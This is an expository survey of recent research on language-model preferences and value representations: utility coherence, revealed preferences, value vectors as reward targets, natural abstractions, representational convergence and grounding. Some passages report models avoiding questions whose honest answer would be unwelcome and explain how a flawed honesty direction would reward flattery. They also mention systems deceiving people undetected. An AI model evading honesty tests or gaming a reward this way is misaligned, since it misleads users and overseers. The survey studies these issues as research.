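Rewording a question alone seems to have little effect on the preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues repeated their questions in seven languages, with typos, with different labels for the options and after long passages of code, and GPT-4o's utilities stayed highly correlated across these versions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices across 262 paraphrased dilemmas.

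Changing the permitted answers matters much more. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, it favoured some countries over others. When they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends", and these made up between 48% and 100% of answers about stated preferences.

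Khan and colleagues attribute the unequal ratings to the forced choice. This conclusion is premature because training would teach a model to answer "no preference" about human lives even if it had one. A person hiding a bias would give the same answer. Neither the forced choice nor the version with a "no preference" option shows whom the model would favour if it were allocating ambulances.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose an outcome at least as often after it improves. On average, this held across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, even though models put two versions of the same outcome in the right order 97% of the time.

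A model fails the test if it shows a single small dip, but passes if it ignores the improvements altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the best result, at 80%, but it reliably chose outcomes more often as they improved in just 58% of cases, the lowest figure in the study. For GPT-5.4 nano without reasoning, the figures were 25% and 86%. Still, the results are a reason not to treat a good fit on fixed outcomes as a complete set of values. Ajayi and colleagues also found that the full GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, so this kind of coherence doesn't simply increase with model size.

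A model may instead have several rankings and draw on a different one each time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Such cycles were more common than one ranking plus random noise would produce, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did.

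It took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings to explain OLMo 3 7B's comparisons of city populations, and 2.4 to explain its answers to the moral dilemmas. Cities have only one correct order by population, so at least some of the extra rankings for cities must be patterns of error. The extra rankings for the moral dilemmas may also be patterns of error rather than competing values.

### When the choice has consequences

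In most of these experiments, the model's answer has no consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made each of 20 models carry out the task it had chosen. More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer preference cycles, which supports Mazeika and colleagues. This is compatible with the result for GPT-5.4, because a model can rank whole tasks consistently and still choose inconsistently when one option improves slightly.

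The models avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. These questions scored 310 Elo points lower than otherwise similar ones, so a model would choose one over a similar question about 14% of the time. An honesty vector might not capture this preference, because a model can recognise honesty and answer truthfully when it has to, while still choosing questions that don't test its honesty.

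In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won, and judges compared the entries without seeing this promise.

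| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no promised outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the fitted utilities predicted 94% of new forced choices. A plain appeal improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. The last row shows that models did worse work for harmful causes, which complicates the conclusion that preferences have no effect on effort. Training may have taught them to avoid helping with such causes. Zhou and Ackerman therefore found a value-related effect on behaviour, but the models' own rankings of outcomes didn't predict it.

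### A model's own concept as a training target

Early work on AI safety worried that human values are too numerous, and too often unspoken, for anyone to write down. In an example that Mazeika and colleagues retell, a robot has to make dinner, finds the fridge empty and cooks the family cat. A current language model knows perfectly well that this is wrong. Some people conclude that developers no longer need to write the values down, because they could use the concept the model already has:

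1. Find a direction that tracks human values in the model's activations and test it.
2. Let the system in training propose actions, and score a description of each by its projection onto the direction.
3. Reward high scores until the system reliably chooses actions that get them.

One objection is that having a concept doesn't make anyone act on it. A swindler, for example, has to understand honesty very well. Step 1 supplies the ability to judge what is honest, which the swindler already has.

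The training in step 3 rewards whatever the direction measures, including its mistakes, so it may not supply the right motive, even though defenders can answer that this is its purpose. Suppose an honesty direction gives each answer a score of h + 0.3p, where h is honesty and p is politeness. This works well on ordinary texts, where politeness varies little, but a system in training can produce much more polite answers. A blunt, honest answer with h = 1 and p = 0 scores 1, while a dishonest one with h = 0 and p = 10 scores 3, so the reward favours flattery. The direction might also represent what people approve of instead of what is good for them. The two agree in the cat example but differ when a system can deceive people without getting caught.

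The evidence for step 1 is fairly strong for particular values, at least in the sense that models can recognise them in many new texts. The evidence for step 3 is much weaker. Mazeika and colleagues came close to testing it by having language models play citizens with profiles from US census data, then training Llama 3.1 8B to match the citizens' preferences. This raised the model's agreement with the citizens' majority on test questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. Models' knowledge of what people would choose can therefore serve as a training target, at least for forced choices.

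But in open-ended questions, the retrained model picked its highest-utility option only 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. It had learned new preferences between A and B without becoming more likely to follow them elsewhere. A proper test of the proposal would use a value vector as the reward and then give the trained model tasks like Zhou and Ackerman's, in which nobody asks what it prefers.

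## Asking whether models agree and what the vector refers to

Using a value vector as a training target assumes that the model's concept of a value, such as fairness, matches people's. The assumption would be more plausible if separately trained models all learned the same concept. But even then, they might all have learned how people use the word "fair" without tracking fairness itself.

### Natural abstractions

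John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many different kinds of learning system will arrive at the same simplified concepts, because those concepts are the useful ones for prediction. An abstraction f(X) is a summary of something, X, that keeps everything about it that matters for predicting distant things, Y:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)).

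For example, an astronomer who wants to predict a planet's orbit can replace its star with a single point of the same mass. The positions of the star's atoms make no difference at that distance, and the same point mass works for the star's other planets. Learning about mass therefore helps any system that has to predict orbits.

The online post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* makes the same case for fairness, honour, kindness and betrayal. A model that predicts internet text has to predict people, and much of what people do and discuss depends on these values. For example, knowing that a will leaves one daughter far less than the others helps a lot in predicting how relatives and lawyers will react. The post acknowledges that fairness isn't well defined, and predicts that models will learn it about as vaguely as people do.

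Wentworth first gave a probability of about 70%, and later at least 85%, that the hypothesis holds and covers the things people care about. He is less certain that "human values" are a natural abstraction in their own right. For example, people in many societies recognise the freedom to do as one likes, but they disagree about how much security to give up for it. They could hardly have that disagreement without some shared concept of freedom. The hypothesis therefore supports a vector for freedom better than a "human values" vector, which would also have to include the trade-offs between values such as freedom and security.

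There are several objections to applying the hypothesis to values:

- People easily guess the values of those around them but do worse across large cultural gaps. This is Wentworth's own main reason for doubt. He points out that people who have never seen snow will recognise it as a distinct thing once they do, but it's less clear that values work this way. A visitor might come to understand a strict honour code and still not see why anyone would die for it.
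- Several abstractions may be equally useful. John Maxwell distinguishes the claim that there is one natural abstraction from the weaker claim that there is a limited set of useful ones. Equality and proportionality both help to predict complaints about a bonus, so two models could each learn a useful concept of fairness and still disagree.
- Models learn from different data than people do. Some image classifiers rely more on texture than on shape, perhaps partly because they learn from still pictures. Similarly, a language model learns about fairness without ever having received the smaller slice of cake.
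- Very capable models may outgrow human concepts, as physicists outgrew classical mechanics. A model that predicted people better than people can might replace fairness with several finer concepts that have no names.

### Measuring whether models agree

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed more broadly that as neural networks grow, their representations of both text and images converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that visible things are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

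As in the study of 1,036 concepts, researchers compare models by how each one arranges the same inputs. Three measures are common:

- Representational similarity analysis lists how similar each pair of inputs is in each model, then correlates the two lists.
- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of dot products, after centring.
- Mutual nearest neighbours finds the k inputs closest to each input in both models and reports how many they share. If a story about returning a wallet is closest to stories about debt and apology in one model, and to stories about debt and shopping in the other, the overlap for k = 2 is 50%.

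The first two measures are global, because they use every pair of inputs, while the third is local.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can score higher on these measures without having more in common. One reason is that their activations have more dimensions. If two models' activations are independent random noise with d dimensions, their CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, CKA is about 0.5 for 1,000 dimensions and 0.8 for 4,000. The nearest-neighbour measure has a chance level of k/(n − 1) whatever the number of dimensions, which is about 1% for k = 10 and the same 1,000 inputs.

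The other reason is that deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, and two with 36 layers each have 1,296.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by repeatedly shuffling one model's inputs, so that they no longer correspond to the other's, and recalculating the score each time. They find a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceed. An original score s above the threshold becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), and anything lower becomes 0. For example, with a threshold of 0.5, an original score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. If the reported score is the best match over all layers, they also take the best match over all layers in each shuffle.

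After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared on the global measures. Models of text and images still placed the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

Two later works dispute this. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the earlier comparison changed both the scale and the kind of measure. The local measure depended on which inputs are related, while the global ones depended on numerical distances. Separating the two shows that models agree about which inputs are related globally as well as locally, but agree much less about exact distances at either scale. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the maximum over layers can itself remove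 the global trend, so they consider global convergence an open question.

Models therefore probably agree more on which value vectors are close together than on the exact angles between them. An angle of 71 degrees between loyalty and authority in one model is a poor guide to the angle in another. This fits the result for the 1,036 concepts, where the models agreed closely on the order of the similarities.

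Context also seems to change concepts in similar ways across models. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied 23 base models from six families. They measured how the activation for a word such as "fairness" shifts from a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") to one about, for example, the feelings the word evokes. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variance in these shifts across about 1,000 words. Yet the pattern of shifts in one model predicted shifts in another better than chance, even for words left out of the fitting.

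Abstract words shifted in less typical directions than concrete ones. In four models, a word's concreteness correlated negatively with its distance from the average direction of shift (−0.21 to −0.41). A vector for fairness may therefore depend more on the context of its examples than a vector for chairs does, even if all models share this dependence.

### Why agreement is weak evidence about the world

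If ten newspapers print the same agency report, the tenth adds almost nothing to the evidence that it is true. Language models have a similar problem because they learn from overlapping collections of text. Suppose the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. Averaging N models is then worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent models. For ρ = 0.9, 100 models are worth about 1.1. If most of the text describes a custom as fair, every model is likely to learn that description, and their agreement won't show whether the custom is fair.

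Agreement between text and image models is better evidence because their data differ more. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an experiment that matched pictures to category names using only the arrangement of each set, without any examples of correct pairs. With ten categories, it got 51.1% right, compared with 10% for guessing. But the categories were visible things like frogs and ships, whereas a photograph of two workers being paid doesn't show whether one deserved more.

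Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share a structure but reject the Platonic explanation. They suggest the structure could come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information or from conditions on Earth, since people produced or selected all the data. An independent test of fairness would need data from beings with different brains and societies, and nobody has such data.

Agreement between models is still useful because it shows that a vector is not an accident of one training run. If a researcher only wants to know how people use the word "fair", human writing is the right source, although the writers may not represent everyone.

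### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how someone who knows no language could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, since every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask a similar question about language models. They ask how the vectors of a model trained on text can be about things in the world, and not just about other text, independently of how people interpret them.

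The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difficulty by imagining an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages and eventually starts replying in place of one islander. If the other complains that it's unfair to have to gather all the firewood, the octopus might suggest taking turns. But it has never seen firewood or shared any work, so its message seems to have meaning only for the islander.

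Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five things that people call "grounding". The examples apply them to fairness.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and what it is about | "Fair" and actual fair divisions |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and representations of perception or movement | "Unfair" and the sight of a smaller slice of cake |
| Relational | A representation and other representations | "Fair" and "equal", "deserve" and "cheat" |
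| Communicative | Different speakers' uses of a word | Two sisters agree on what would count as a fair split |
| Epistemic | A representation and stored information | "Fair dismissal" and a database of court rulings |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations to other representations. Even a camera wouldn't be enough by itself, since a model could learn patterns in the pixels without representing what the pictures show.

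### Meaning from relations

According to conceptual-role theories, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. This account works well for "and". Anyone who can infer "it is cold and wet" from "it is cold" and "it is wet", and can infer each of those from "it is cold and wet", has learned most of what the word means. Language models are good at learning such relations, and the similarities between value vectors may partly reflect them.

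The main objection is that many different networks of concepts can be coherent, and the relations within a network don't determine which one fits the world. For example, replacing every value vector with its negative leaves all the cosine similarities unchanged, because (−a)·(−b) = a·b. The similarities therefore can't show which end of the fairness direction represents fairness.

Relations between concepts can provide part of the meaning of "fair", but probably not all of it. Those who think such relations are enough can argue that value words are more like "and" than like "coconut", since there is no object called fairness to point at. Much of what people learn about fairness does consist of inferences, such as that the victim of an unfair decision has grounds for complaint. But applying the concept also requires recognising that someone got less food or had to work longer.

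According to structural-correspondence theories, a set of internal states can represent things in the world if relations between the states match relations between those things. In rats, for example, certain brain cells respond to particular places, and the connections between cells match the distances between places closely enough for the rat to plan a route. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) reviews similar matches in language models. Activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and activations for historical events follow the order of the events' dates.

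A match alone does little to show what the vectors represent. Suppose a model places benevolence close to universalism and both far from power. Paris, Brussels and Tokyo have the same arrangement, but the vectors don't represent these cities. Williams therefore also requires that the system exploit the match, meaning that its success at some task depends on how good the match is. The rat's brain cells meet this condition because a less accurate map would lead to worse routes.

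The way people use colour words also matches the arrangement of colours, so a language model might exploit only the pattern in the text, and its match with real colours would be a side effect. Williams thinks language models may still represent the world, but says that showing this requires evidence about the tasks they perform and how they succeed at them.

The same difficulty applies to Schwartz's circle. When the side effects of steering follow the circle, the model could be using people's priorities or only the similar pattern in what they write. A researcher could tell these apart by finding a population whose priorities differ from what its texts suggest, and testing which of the two the model predicts better.

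### The argument that model outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the idea that anything a language model writes has a literal meaning. Their argument has two premises:

1. The meaning of a sentence on a particular occasion depends on the speaker's intentions.
2. Language models don't have the necessary intentions.

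They defend the first premise with the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Suppose Sita says this because she believes she sees an animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. The others assume she means the cricket bat, yet her statement still seems false because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence without intending either meaning, nothing would determine which kind of bat the sentence was about.

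"The result was fair" has the same problem, since it can mean that the result was just or mediocre. Even when "fair" clearly means "just", the speaker may have equality or proportionality in mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could have meant something else under different conventions. They accept that people can learn true things from a model's output, but don't think this makes the output meaningful.

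The best reply to their argument combines two ideas. The first is that words can inherit their reference from earlier speakers. People today never met Napoleon, but their use of his name goes back through books and teachers to people who did. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes work by Mandelkern and Linzen and by Koch that applies this idea to language models, since the words in their training text also have a history of use.

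Inheritance alone doesn't settle which meaning of "bat" a model is using, since both meanings have such a history. The second idea is that the model's activations can select one. Rhee argues that context determines which of a word's associations become active, which is how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. If changing an activation from the animal sense of "bat" to the sporting one makes the model write about a broken window instead of flapping wings, there is a fact about which sense guided the text.

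Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that this is still not an intention. The dispute would then be about whether meaning requires an intention or only something that serves the same function. Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative form of reference, without human understanding.

The value vector can be useful whether or not the model's sentences have literal meaning. The height of the mercury in a thermometer carries information about the temperature, even though the thermometer doesn't mean anything by it. In the same way, activations could carry information about whether a story is about cruelty.

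### Three conditions for representation

Most philosophers think a state must do more than carry information, as a thermometer reading does, to count as a representation. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe three conditions: the internal state carries information about something, the system uses the state because of that information, and the state can be wrong. Many vectors for particular values meet the first condition, and some steering results suggest that models also meet the second.

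The third condition is harder to test. A frog's visual system responds to small pellets as well as flies. The response to a pellet seems like an error, but we could equally well say that the system correctly detects small dark moving things. The same ambiguity arises when polite lies score high on an honesty vector. The vector might be an inaccurate measure of honesty or an accurate measure of a mixture of honesty and politeness.

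Coelho Mollo and Millière resolve the ambiguity by looking at what the detector was selected for. Frogs with these detectors survived because they caught flies, so detecting flies is the detector's function and a response to a pellet is a mistake. For language models, training takes the place of evolution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the final version of their paper, argues that a state refers to something if it carries information about it and training selected the state for that reason. When developers reward a model for accurate answers, they select states that track the facts. Predicting text may have been enough to select such states in the model that learned to play Othello, because keeping track of the board helped it predict the next move.

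Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that this account is convincing for frogs, because a frog that misses flies goes hungry, but that developers select a model's states for producing acceptable language, so any connection those states have to the world is borrowed from the human raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply to a similar worry with the example of enriched uranium. Most people have never encountered any, but they can talk about it because they learned the word from others. This is a good answer to the complaint that the connection is indirect, but people who learn about uranium from books, unlike a model trained only on text, also have direct contact with many other things.

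A model's reliance on raters' judgement matters more for values than for facts. A rater can look up whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, but to decide whether an answer is fair, they have only their own judgement, other people's judgements and the developer's instructions. Training on these ratings therefore selects internal states that track what raters call fair. Whether those states also track fairness depends on how good the raters' judgement is.

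Researchers also need to distinguish an error in the model from an error in the vector. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) proposes that researchers first state what standard of meaning they are using, then record which parts of the test belong to the system. Anything the evaluator supplies counts as part of the measuring instrument, and this includes a difference-in-means vector, because the researcher calculated it. If the vector does not separate honesty from politeness, the examples may be at fault, and the model itself may distinguish the two perfectly well.

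Quigley and Maynard tried their method on a set of pretrained word vectors. They found evidence that the mechanism they tested contributed to performance, but could not establish that training had kept it because of that contribution. Steering experiments on value vectors have the same limitation. They show what a direction does now, but not why the model acquired it.

A direction may also represent something that no human word describes. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could give models partly "alien" concepts, because what counts as success differs between models and people. A direction labelled "fairness" might then track a feature that helps predict text and only roughly coincides with fairness.

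### What it would mean for a value vector to be wrong

We can only call a fairness vector wrong by some standard of fairness. Suppose nearly everyone in a country thinks a law that gives a wife's property to her husband is fair. A vector built from their judgements would give a description of that law a high fairness score. Philosophers disagree about whether that score would be a mistake.

| View | Is the high score wrong? |
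|---|---|
| Moral realism: some things are fair or unfair whatever anyone thinks | Yes, if the law is in fact unfair |
| Error theory: moral claims describe facts that don't exist | Yes, if the score is a claim that the law is fair, but a claim that it is unfair would also be false |
| Expressivism: moral claims express attitudes | Calling it wrong expresses disapproval of the law and doesn't report a mismatch with an independent fact |
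| Fairness is a fact about the attitudes of a society | No, if the relevant society is this one |
| Fairness is what people would endorse on reflection | It depends on what they would think after considering the wives' situation |

Error theory and expressivism are both forms of anti-realism. Under realism, a whole society and every model trained on its writing could be wrong about what is fair, which is the most serious kind of error. But realists disagree about what is fair, so realism doesn't give researchers the labels they would need to detect this error.

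A vector for what people call fair doesn't depend on resolving this dispute. A researcher can choose a population, a date, a question and a set of texts, and define y(x) as the share of that population who would call the conduct in text x fair. If people disagree, y(x) may be 0.5, which is a perfectly good number even for a contested concept. The direction that best predicts these shares from the activations, in the sense of having the smallest average squared error, is

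w = Σ⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c lists the covariance of each activation dimension with y. As long as the texts vary in every direction of the activation space, there is exactly one such w. It may predict the shares badly, because a best straight line exists even for data that follow a curve, but its definition is clear.

Anyone can also check this vector's predictions against a survey. If the vector predicts that 90% of people consider the property law fair and a good survey finds 40%, the prediction is wrong on every view in the table, whether or not the law is fair.

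Now suppose that there are facts about fairness, and call the correct score y\*. People's judgements are then y = y\* + e, where e is their error. The best direction for their judgements is

w = w\* + Σ⁻¹cₑ,

where w\* is the best direction for fairness itself and cₑ is the covariance of the activations with people's errors. If the errors are unrelated to anything in the activations, the second term is 0, and predicting what people call fair leads to the same direction as predicting what is fair.

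If the errors are systematic, the directions differ. For example, activations might have two uncorrelated dimensions of equal variance, one for equal treatment and one for how customary a practice is. If fairness depends only on equal treatment, w\* might be (0.4, 0). If people also tend to mistake custom for fairness, the direction learned from their judgements might be (0.4, 0.3), about 37 degrees from w\*. Collecting more judgements with the same bias would only estimate (0.4, 0.3) more precisely.

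If there are no facts about fairness, y\* and w\* don't exist, so we can't define a vector for what is fair. The vector for what people call fair is still (0.4, 0.3), because it depends only on the texts, the model's activations and people's answers.
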